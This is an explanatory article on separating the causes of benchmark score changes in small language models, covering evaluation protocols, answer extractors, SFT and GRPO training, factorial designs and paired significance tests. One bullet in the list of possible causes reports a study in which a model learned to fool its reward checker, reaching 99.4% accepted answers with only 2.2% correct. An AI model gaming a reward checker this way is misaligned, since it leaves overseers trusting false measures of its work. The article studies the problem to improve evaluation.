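# Separating the causes of a benchmark score change in small language models

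## What a benchmark score measures and why it can change

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a benchmark score is the share of those questions that a scoring program marks as correct. Researchers use scores to compare language models and to judge whether further training has improved one. These comparisons are easy to get wrong for small language models, which here means models with up to about 8 billion (8B) parameters, the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts. A score depends both on the weights and on the evaluation protocol, which is everything else that is fixed during the test, including the wording of the prompt, the length allowed for an answer, and the program that finds the answer in the text. A change in the protocol can move a score by tens of points while the weights stay the same.

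### One question from prompt to score

One question in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, asks for the average speed of a girl called Anna who runs 100 metres. The options are 2, 5, 20 and 25 m/s, and the correct answer is B, 5 m/s. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gave this question to two 7B models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Both chose B, but a common type of scoring program marked only the second model correct.

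A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and wrong options that are easy to rule out improve the odds of guessing correctly. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged 55% of the ARC items it examined because a model picked the right option when shown only the choices. Some of those picks were presumably luck.

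Evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question, and the order of those examples can change the score substantially. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Five orders on one model are too few to establish a typical effect size.

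Software then wraps the prompt in a chat template, which adds the special tokens and role markers used to format messages for a chat model. A template can also add instructions. The default template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around its content, so the model receives this instruction even when the prompt doesn't specify a format.

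The template also affects where in its response the model puts the answer. Some tests don't let the model write anything. They compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options and take the highest. lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, runs MMLU this way by default. When Verma scored the answer letters this way at the first position after a chat template, a 14B Qwen model got 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The same weights got 77.2% when the model could write an answer and a program read the letter from it. Evidently, this model would not have put its letter in the first position. The equivalent gap was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so no standard correction exists.

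If the model writes its answer, it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time until it emits a stop token or reaches the token limit. Verma changed only that limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 8 tokens, the model scored 0.08%. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, with 59.2% of its answers cut off. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%, and almost all of its answers were complete.

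A program called the answer extractor then finds the final answer in the text. Anna's original model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while her retrained model put B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes finds no answer in the original model's response, so that response counts as wrong. Lyu wrote a second extractor that also accepts a letter in other places, such as after "the answer is" or "Answer:", and it gives both models credit.

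Searching more of the response for an answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Verma ran three extractors over the same stored set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and a loose search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, because it kept picking up intermediate arithmetic. Such errors can also favour one model over another. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response, so a model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong was marked wrong. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model, which wrote shorter responses, a false lead of 29.8 points.

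Scoring can go wrong even when it only compares a letter with the key. One extractor in Lyu's study returns the entire response when it finds no box, and the comparison then uses only the first character, so a response that begins with "Answer" is scored as option A. Such errors gave the original models credit on 7.0% of their multiple-choice outputs outside mathematics. Written answers can also be scored incorrectly. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, had marked "2-6" wrong when a model typed a longer dash than the one in the key. After eleven such items were changed to multiple choice, every model gained between 0.3 and 4.8 points, though the visible options may also have made the items easier.

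Last, the program averages the results. Suppose a model answers 500 questions, 400 of its responses are readable, and 300 of those are right. Its score is 60% if unreadable responses count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator drops them. Lyu counts them as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops them, but this made little difference because 99.9% of responses were readable. That percentage can be far lower for small models.

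### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions with example answers. The model learns to predict each answer one token at a time, with the same loss that Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes out for the original training of language models:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

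Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ are the weights. Each term in the sum is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. In SFT, the sum usually covers only the tokens of the example answer.

This formula does not distinguish the answer from the words around it. In "The answer is B", the letter is one term and the other words supply the rest. Those other words are the same in every example, so a model can learn them from very little data, while the right letter changes with each question.

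Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a program checks each one, and the program issues a reward, usually 1 or 0. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

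$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference version. As Dang and Ngo (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, the group's average serves as the baseline, so training doesn't need a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate one.

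Suppose GRPO samples four answers to the question about Anna, and the checker accepts only a boxed B:

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Divides distance by time, ends with a boxed B | 1 | +1 |
| Divides distance by time, ends with "The correct answer is B" | 0 | −1 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip, ends with a boxed C | 0 | −1 |
| Shows no working, guesses a boxed B | 1 | +1 |

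The mean reward is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus 1. (Programs that use the sample formula, with $G-1$ in the denominator, get a standard deviation of 0.58 and advantages of about 0.87, with the same signs.) Training therefore discourages the second answer, which is correct, as strongly as the wrong one, and reinforces the fourth, which is a guess, as strongly as the sound solution. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the rewards would contribute nothing to the update.

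The accuracy reward in Dang and Ngo's experiments on a 1.5B model requires a boxed answer, so it depends on format as well as correctness.

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models the chance that flawed reasoning still reaches the correct answer as $(1-\lambda)s + \lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to choose the right option when it isn't guessing. Weak wrong options increase $s$. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term, and a model that simply guesses on a four-option question is still right a quarter of the time.

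### What can lie behind a gain

Given this pipeline and these two kinds of training, a higher score has seven possible causes, and several can act at once.

- *Protocol alignment*: the test now uses the prompt format the model learned in training, or the training used the test's format. Even the number of options can matter. Guo and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models on versions of one test with two to ten options, and performance was best on average when training and test had the same number. On ten-option questions Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.6% after ten-option training and 52.4% after two-option training.
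- *Format learning*: the model now writes its answers where the extractor looks, which Lyu found to be most of the reported multiple-choice gain outside mathematics on four 7B model pairs.
- *Use of explicit reasoning*: the model now works through the problem in text before answering. This can also backfire. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 40.4% on 500 ARC-Challenge questions with a plain prompt, 31.2% with a request for reasoning, and 50.8% with that request plus solved examples. For a model that can score 93% on GSM8K, 31% on school science looks more like a pipeline problem than ignorance, though the scores alone can't settle it.
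- *Better answers*: the model gets more questions right, which is what most readers assume a higher score means.
- *Memorised test items*: the training data contained the test questions or close copies. Guo and colleagues chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5 because of this worry.
- *Reward exploitation*: the model has found a flaw in the training reward. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that the checker accepted rose to 99.4% while the share of correct ones fell to 2.2%. The model there was already fooling the checker in more than half of its answers before the reinforcement learning began.
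- *Chance*: a score from 500 questions comes with a 95% interval of roughly four points either side, and many tests are much smaller. Dang and Ngo report a rise from 63% to 70% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, so the rise amounts to about three problems.

Selecting which results to report can make chance gains more misleading. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) compared trained models with their base models in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the trained model did better in 28. Yet on nearly every metric at least one trained version beat its base, so a paper that reported only those versions could make the method look reliable.

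### What counts as a capability gain

From here on, a capability gain means that a model answers more questions correctly than before under the same protocol and scoring, and that the improvement holds on new questions. Using the same protocol rules out alignment as a cause and gives both versions the same room and instructions to reason. Using the same scoring, with an extractor that can read both versions' answers, rules out format learning. New questions rule out memorisation, and a large enough set of them rules out most of the effect of chance. Reward exploitation is harder to rule out, because a test that reuses the flawed checker will reproduce its errors.

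The definition is deliberately about answers, and it leaves things out. It doesn't ask whether the reasoning behind a correct letter was sound. It also can't distinguish new knowledge from a greater readiness to use old knowledge. In a pilot on MMLU, Lyu found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45.2% of its outputs before reinforcement learning and in 24.2% after it. Among the readable answers, accuracy was 55.8% before and 56.7% after. The trained model got 12.4 points more of the questions right, and if that held on new questions it would be a capability gain by the definition. Most of it came from answering at all. (The two versions answered different subsets of questions, so the near-equal accuracies don't prove equal knowledge either.)

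The definition also gives no credit for following a format, which matters a good deal to someone whose software has to read the output. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong because putting the answer where the prompt asks for it partly tests whether a model can follow instructions in the language of the question.

### Why small models are especially exposed

Small models often miss the requested format. When asked for a boxed answer to multiple-choice questions, the 7B base models behind Lyu's main result produced a box in 42.2% of outputs, and a 32B base model did so in 99.2%, though these models differ in more than size. Answer extraction can also depend on language. The extractor in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* failed on 13.33% of Gemma-3-4B's English responses and 97.99% of its Korean ones. An improved extractor brought the failure rate below 15% for every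 model, so most of those Korean responses did contain an answer.

They also tend to generate text for too long. A model stops on its own only if it produces a stop token, and a base model with little training in ending an answer may go on to generate further questions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B hit the limit on 98.7% of Lyu's items, and the more generous extractor could extract answers from only 6.7% of its multiple-choice outputs outside mathematics. Four 7B models without a chat template hit the limit on 61% to 86% of items, which suggests that missing chat training matters as well as size. Reasoning models run long for a different reason, which is that they can generate a lot of text before answering. The 1.5B model that Dang and Ngo trained often passed 4,096 tokens before it reached an answer, and its early gain on AMC23 had turned into a loss after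 200 training steps.

If a model often gives unreadable answers, almost any intervention that tidies its output will look like an improvement in ability. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) asked models, including a 0.8B and a 4B model, to revise their own answers. Most of the apparent gains came from answers that became readable, and most of the apparent losses came from answers that became unreadable. On two tests, though, revising seemed to help the 4B model beyond making its answers readable.

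Parsing can also affect large models' scores. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics contest, better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Requiring a particular format can also make the answers themselves worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that weaker models made more reasoning errors when they had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The scoring program could already read every completed response, so a better extractor would not have recovered the lost points.

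An easy first check is to count format failures separately from wrong answers. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) does this with a response error rate, the fraction of responses that don't begin with a valid option. Under a scorer that requires the answer to come first, a model with a 60% response error rate cannot score above 40%, even if it could answer every question correctly in another format.

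## Designing the experiment matrix

A reported gain is usually the difference between two scores, the original model's and the trained model's. If the evaluator also added a chat template between the two tests, or asked only the second model to reason before answering, the gain combines the effect of training with the effect of that change. Separating these effects requires testing more than two combinations of model weights and test conditions. Each combination is a *cell*, and the evaluator has to decide which cells to run.

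### Two changes, four cells

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a small model before and after answer-format SFT, which is fine-tuning on examples that mainly teach how to state the final answer. Both versions answer each of 500 questions twice, once from a raw prompt and once with the same prompt inside the chat template.

| Invented scores | Raw prompt | Chat template | Effect of template |
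|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 40% | +16 |
| Fine-tuned model | 42% | 46% | +4 |
| Effect of SFT | +18 | +6 | |

The total gain, from 24% to 46%, is 22 points. An evaluator who changes the protocol first goes through the 40% cell, and so credits the protocol with 16 points and SFT with 6. One who changes SFT first goes through the 42% cell and credits SFT with 18 points and the protocol with 4. Neither has made a mistake. The effect of each change depends on whether the other is already in place, and the size of that dependence is the interaction:

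$$I = (46 - 42) - (40 - 24) = 4 - 16 = -12$$

The interaction is negative because the two changes together add 22 points, less than the sum of their separate gains (16 + 18 = 34).

A common approach is to average each change's effect over the two orders, which gives the protocol (16 + 4)/2 = 10 points and SFT (18 + 6)/2 = 12. These averages are called main effects, and here they add up to the full 22-point gain. But the experiment doesn't show that SFT caused 12 of those points.

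The template alone fixes 80 questions, SFT alone fixes 90, and both together fix 110. If neither change ever spoils a correct answer, and no question needs both changes, then either change alone would fix 60 of these questions, perhaps because both get the model to put its answer where the extractor looks. Since either change is enough for those 60, there is no fact about which one fixed them when both are applied. Averaging treats the changes equally and credits 30 questions to each, but crediting all 60 to the template would fit the four scores equally well.

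The average also describes a situation that never occurs. SFT is worth 18 points with raw prompts and 6 with the template, and 12 with neither. A team that will always use the template should expect 6. The evaluator should therefore publish all four cells and the interaction, with the averages as an optional extra. (Whether an interaction of −12 could be chance depends on which questions each cell got right, which the percentages don't show.)

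### Interactions in published experiments

The 24% and 46% scores are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both weights and protocol. Researchers make the same kind of comparison when they study how safety training changes a model's activations, the vectors it computes while reading a prompt. They subtract the base model's activations on raw text from the aligned (safety-trained) model's activations under a chat template. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, collected activations for all four combinations of base or aligned weights and raw or chat input, using three pairs of models with 7B to 9B parameters. The base models had no chat template, so Nakamura used the aligned models' templates for them.

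The outcome was the effective rank, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activation differences. On 200 harmful requests, the corner-to-corner comparison for Llama-3.1-8B gave about 46 directions, compared with 12 when both sides used the chat template. Across the three pairs, the mismatched template inflated the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

Even with the template matched, the main direction in Nakamura's comparison had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 (1 is perfect alignment) with a direction that earlier work had linked to refusing harmful requests. After Nakamura subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless requests, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.86, so the right contrast depends on the question. A 3.9-fold inflation in effective rank doesn't show what share of a benchmark gain a template might explain, because effective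 ranks don't add up the way percentage points do.

An interaction can also reverse the sign of an effect. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine, asking it to choose the syndromes that fit each patient. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit. One factor was a requirement to answer on a single line using only the listed candidates. The other combined medical knowledge with a "causal chain", a prescribed sequence of reasoning steps.

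| Qwen3-4B, syndrome score | No required format | Required format |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bundle | 0.481 | 0.240 |
| With the bundle | 0.388 | 0.392 |

Requiring the format halves the score without the bundle but makes almost no difference with it. The bundle lowers the score by 0.093 when the format is free and raises it by 0.152 when the format is required. Averaging these two effects gives about +0.03, which looks like a small, harmless benefit but describes neither case well.

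The format-only score of 0.240 comes from a single run. The other three cells had three runs each, with standard deviations of no more than 0.01, so a drop of 0.24 is unlikely to be noise. It's less certain which part of the bundle matters. Liu and colleagues credit the causal chain, because removing all the medical knowledge from their full system changed the syndrome score by only 0.001. But the full system also required the model to check every candidate against the evidence, so this is an indirect argument about the cells above. They call the design a completed factorial of three factors, with this evidence check as the third, but it has six of the eight cells. The two missing cells would have used the check without the bundle.

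The same format requirement raised the score of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.289 to 0.413. That model had failed to give a readable answer in 61.5% of cases, so a required format could help it far more.

Sometimes a single combination of settings causes nearly all of the spread in scores. In Verma's sweep, a 14B Qwen model scored 21.1% when a chat template was combined with scoring at the first answer position. The other three configurations scored over 50 points higher and were within 2.00 points of each other. An average effect for the template would hide that it did little harm except with that scoring method.

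Interactions are especially likely when a model is trained on one answer format and tested on another. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) describes a fully crossed experiment that trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different answer conventions, then tested each version with requests for both. Before training, 95.45% of responses on GSM8K contained an answer after hash signs when the prompt asked for one. After RLVR with boxed answers, that share fell by between 35 and 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Testing only with requests for boxed answers would not have revealed the drop, and a single training run might not have revealed it either.

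Fine-tuning can make a model even more dependent on one prompt. In *Augur* (2026), a fine-tuned 32B model scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the prompt from its intended application. The test had only 11 cases, but the difference between zero and eight correct answers is still large. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of mock politeness, a trained model scored 59.3 with the standard prompt and 74.5 with the prompt format from its training. Those two scores are only half of a 2×2 design of model and prompt, and without the other half we can't rule out that the original model would have gained just as much from the second prompt.

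### Choosing the factors

Testing the causes in this reference requires four factors with two levels each. The chat protocol is either a raw prompt or the same words in the chat template. For explicit reasoning, the prompt asks the model either to answer immediately or to work through the problem first. Answer-format SFT and RLVR are each absent or present, and unlike the first two factors, each requires a training run.

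Each switch should change exactly one thing, which is harder than it sounds. Lyu wrote two prompts that differed by one sentence, a request for a boxed answer. But the default template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B already includes such a request, so that model and its two RL versions received it with both prompts. Liu and colleagues put the format requirement and the evidence check in the same block of their prompt, so removing the block removed both, and they had to run more cells to separate them.

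Reasoning may also be on when the evaluator thinks it is off. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with its built-in thinking mode enabled, and adding a standard request to reason step by step raised the syndrome score only from 0.481 to 0.487. The model was presumably reasoning in both cells, so the small difference doesn't show that reasoning is useless on this task. Reading a few outputs from each cell before the full run would catch this problem.

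To isolate the template's effect, a test must keep the prompt's content the same. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) did this with 200 mathematics questions and one solved example in every prompt. Adding the template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually substantially, so the 16-point benefit in the invented example is not a safe default.

The original model should also be tested with every test-time advantage that the trained model gets. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a 33.13% baseline for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,319 questions, answering directly without reasoning. If the trained versions reason before answering, comparing them with that baseline mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of RLVR. Comparisons between the study's rewards are safer because those runs shared their training settings and token limits.

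Some settings can be left out of the matrix. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), neither removing the formatting component of the reward nor doubling the training from two epochs to four made much difference to final performance. An evaluator with similar pilot results could reasonably hold both constant, though a setting with no effect in the pilot might have one in combination with another factor.

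### A full factorial or a ladder

A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors, so four factors need $2^4 = 16$ cells. A ladder starts with the original set-up and adds one change at a time, so it needs five cells. In the table below, the numbers mark one possible ladder and "core" marks the six most important cells.

| Model weights | Raw prompt, direct answer | Raw prompt, reasoning | Chat template, direct answer | Chat template, reasoning |
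|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, core | | 2 | core |
| SFT only | | | 3 | 4, core |
| RLVR only | | | | core |
| SFT, then RLVR | core | | | 5, core |

Each step of the ladder measures the effect of a change when all the earlier ones are already in place. If a team has already committed to the template, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 is the right estimate of what SFT adds for direct answers. But four changes can come in 24 different orders, and each order can divide the credit differently. Averaging a change's credit over all the orders gives its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but they are a convention for the same reason as before. Ordinary main effects, which average over all the other settings equally, may not add up to the total with three or more factors.

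The ladder also saves less compute than it seems to. Its five cells need two training runs, SFT and then RLVR on top of it. The full design needs only one more, RLVR applied directly to the original model. With 500 questions, the full design also requires generating 8,000 answers instead of 2,500, but this takes little compute compared with training. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* reports all 84 combinations of its models, datasets and prompting methods on a matched set of 238 examples.

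More importantly, this ladder never tests the original model with both the template and reasoning, so it can't show whether the two kinds of training improve the model under the conditions of its final test, which is often the main claim. The core cells fix this by covering all four sets of weights under the final protocol, plus the original and final models under the starting protocol. The cells under the final protocol separate the effects of SFT and RLVR. Comparing the original and final models under both protocols shows how much the total effect of training depends on the protocol. If it depends heavily, the evaluator can fill in the other cells to find out whether the template or the reasoning is responsible.

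The RLVR-only cell helps show what SFT contributes before reinforcement learning, which can be very different from what it contributes alone. This cell is the easiest one to skip, because it requires a training run for a model that nobody may plan to use. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO reached 35.00% without prior SFT and 69.30% after SFT on eight examples with the right form but corrupted reasoning. Across the experiments, accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with accuracy after GRPO, so the SFT score would have been a poor guide to the value of the SFT stage. Similarly, in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, SFT that taught only the interface made gains from GRPO possible in both training runs.

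The contribution of SFT can also vary with model size. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems with reasoning in Swahili:

| Qwen3 size | Before training | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 40.8% | 51.2% | 57.6% |
| 14B | 52.8% | 53.6% | 65.6% |
| 32B | 32.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Running SFT before GRPO adds 6.4 points at 8B, 12.0 at 14B and 2.0 at 32B. Each cell is one training run, and the 8B difference is modest relative to its standard errors, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Measuring the interaction between SFT and GRPO also requires a fourth score, for SFT alone, which these columns lack. Without it, we can't tell whether SFT added nearly all of the 12 points at 14B by itself or made GRPO more effective.

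Leaving a cell out of the matrix means assuming what its result would have been. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the ranking of several training methods reversed between 3B and 7B models. The 7B runs all used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so LoRA might have caused the reversal. Li used a 2×2 design to compare LoRA with full training at each size, but full training at 7B did not fit on the available hardware. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave nearly the same results, and Li concluded that size was the likely cause. That is a sensible guess, but it assumes that LoRA also makes little difference at 7B, which the missing runs would have tested.

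Eight searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no study that crosses all four factors in one small model. Each published design covers part of the matrix. Lyu, for example, crosses RLVR with two prompts but deliberately excludes SFT, accepting only pairs in which reinforcement learning started directly from a public base model. This rule excluded twelve other candidate pairs. How the four factors combine in one small model is therefore still unknown, and adding up effects from separate studies would assume that the factors don't interact.

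### What to hold fixed

Every cell needs the same questions, solved examples and order of answer options. Lyu fixed the questions before generating any output, which removes the temptation to drop awkward ones later. For each cell, Verma recommends recording the template, the number, text and order of the examples, the format of the options, the scoring method and token position, the rules for normalising answers, and the tokenizer. The model version should be recorded too, especially for models accessed through an online service. The service that Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched to a newer model without notice during their experiments.

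Decoding settings can matter as much as the prompt. Liu and colleagues reran their system on Qwen3-32B after lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from 0.6 to 0. The syndrome score did not change significantly, but the score on a companion task, identifying the mechanism of the disease, fell from 0.411 to 0.201.

The same token limit affects some cells more than others. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), two of the GRPO-trained models ran out of tokens on 13% of the hard problems, so their scores there are lower bounds. A good compromise is to use one limit for every cell, set high enough that even the cell with the longest outputs rarely reaches it, and to report how often each cell does.

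Recording the length of each answer also helps. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash up to 32,768 tokens with their system and 8,192 without it, but they had saved running times rather than token counts. On the syndrome task, the fastest baseline answer to use all 8,192 tokens took 66.9 seconds, so they reasoned that any answer their system produced in less time must have used fewer tokens. The gain remained among the previously unreliable cases that met this test in every run, but there were only 17 such cases on one task and 7 on the other.

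A single scoring program can still treat models unequally. Li's 3B base model scored 10.69% with a strict extractor and 62.9% with a flexible one. The 7B base model scored 75.82% with the strict extractor, so most of its apparent 65-point lead probably reflects how the 3B model wrote its answers. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B in *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) scored 0 out of 200, although spot checks found correct reasoning and answers. Evaluators who store every full response can correct such problems without rerunning the models.

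Training data and compute are the hardest to match. GRPO has to generate its own answers and SFT does not, so equal numbers of questions do not mean equal compute. Li kept the optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same and changed the training loss. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) instead searched for the best settings separately for SFT and RLVR, then ran each method's best settings with five random seeds on each of three models, for 30 runs in total. Identical settings can put one method at a disadvantage, and separate tuning avoids this if both methods get a similar search budget.

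The same study also picked the SFT checkpoint whose validation score was closest to that of the matching RLVR run. This made sense because the researchers were studying drift in the model's language and wanted to rule out accuracy as the explanation. In an experiment about accuracy, matching the scores would remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

A model trained with both SFT and RLVR has also had more training than a model trained with either one alone. A control run with the same amount of training, but not on the intended behavior, can show whether that difference matters. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used such a control in training models to follow a supplied text when it conflicts with their memorized knowledge. SFT on conflicting texts raised the rate at which the model followed the text by 0.062 over the base model, but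 by only 0.044 over SFT without conflicts. More than a quarter of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning that did not teach the intended behavior. For RLVR, runs with random or format-only rewards serve as similar controls.

Each trained cell should have several training runs, and the evaluator should check that they differ. Li found that a bug in random seed handling had made supposedly independent runs identical, so their scores did not vary. After the fix, the standard deviation between runs reached 2.01 points for one method at 3B.

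## Testing differences on the same questions

In the invented experiment, answer-format SFT raised the score under the chat template from 40% to 46%, which is 200 correct answers out of 500 before training and 230 after it. To judge whether luck could explain those 30 extra answers, the evaluator needs more than the two totals. Both models answered the same questions, so each question has a result from each model:

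| Invented counts | Fine-tuned correct | Fine-tuned wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Original wrong | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 230 | 270 | 500 |

The fine-tuned model correctly answered 80 questions that the original model got wrong, and missed 50 that the original got right. Only these 130 questions, called discordant pairs, show which model did better, because on the other 370 both models were right or both were wrong.

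A test that ignores the pairing treats the scores as if each model had answered its own random set of 500 questions, so it has to allow for one set being easier. Giving both models the same questions rules that out, and models also tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two models' results were unrelated, we would expect about 246 discordant pairs instead of 130.

The totals can't replace the table. Scores of 200 and 230 would also result from 35 gains and 5 losses, which would almost never happen by chance, or from 150 gains and 120 losses, which easily could. Evaluators therefore need to store a result for every question in every cell.

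### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split between gains and losses would be if the two were equally likely. Each discordant pair is then like a coin toss. With $b$ gains, $c$ losses and $m = b + c$, the exact version adds up the binomial probabilities of every split at least this uneven, in both directions:

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{m}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{m}\right)$$

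For 80 gains and 50 losses, this is twice the probability of 50 or fewer heads in 130 tosses, so $p \approx 0.011$. The chi-square version approximates the same calculation:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{29^2}{130} \approx 6.47$$

With one degree of freedom this also gives $p \approx 0.011$. The 1 subtracted in the numerator is a continuity correction, which compensates for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Without it the statistic is 6.92 and $p$ is about 0.009. The exact test runs instantly on a computer, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

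An ordinary two-sample test on the same scores gives $p \approx 0.055$, so at the usual 0.05 threshold the gain is significant under the paired test but not under this one. The paired test is the right one here because the scores being compared come from the same questions, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing either result.

The exact test also shows when a benchmark is too small for a score change to be significant. If a model gains five questions and loses none, $p$ is 0.0625, so no result with fewer than six discordant pairs can reach 0.05. Dang and Ngo report a net rise of about three problems on AMC23. Even with no losses, three gains would give $p = 0.25$.

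### An interval for the difference

A p-value gives no idea of how large the gain might be, so the evaluator should report a confidence interval as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives one from the difference on each question, $d_i$, which is 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these values divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For right-or-wrong answers it simplifies to

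$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b + c}{n} - \left(\frac{b - c}{n}\right)^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.26 - 0.0036}{500}} \approx 0.0226$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the gain is 6 ± 4.4 points, or roughly 1.6 to 10.4. The unpaired interval is 6 ± 6.1, which includes zero.

If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, the fine-tuned model's gain of 30 correct answers on these 500 questions is certain. The interval estimates the gain across a much larger population of questions, from which Miller treats these 500 as a random sample. Few benchmarks are really random samples, so the interval is weak evidence about the gain on other kinds of questions.

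It also relies on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such approximations are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions but unreliable below a few hundred. The exact McNemar test doesn't use a normal approximation, but with few discordant pairs it can detect only large imbalances.

Published papers often give total scores without results for each question. The paired standard error can then be estimated with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across many benchmarks and pairs of language models, the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, when each model answered each question once. For a 40% score on 500 questions, the rule gives 0.0219, close to the 0.0226 calculated from the full table. It can be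 less accurate for pairs of models that are unusually similar or different, so results for each question are better when they are available.

### How many questions are enough

Before running the experiment, the evaluator can work out how many questions it needs. The answer depends on the size of the gain worth detecting, $\delta$, and on the share of discordant pairs, $p_d$. For a two-sided McNemar test,

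$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_d} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ sets the power, the chance of detecting a true gain of size $\delta$, at 80%. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. With 26% discordant pairs, detecting a 6-point gain takes about 565 questions, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 2,265.

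The invented experiment, with 500 questions, had about a 75% chance of detecting a true 6-point gain and a 26% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. A significant result from such a weak test is also likely to overestimate the gain. With 130 discordant pairs, the exact test needs a split of at least 77 to 53 for significance at the 0.05 level, which is an apparent gain of 4.8 points. A true 3-point gain could therefore reach significance only if the experiment overestimated it.

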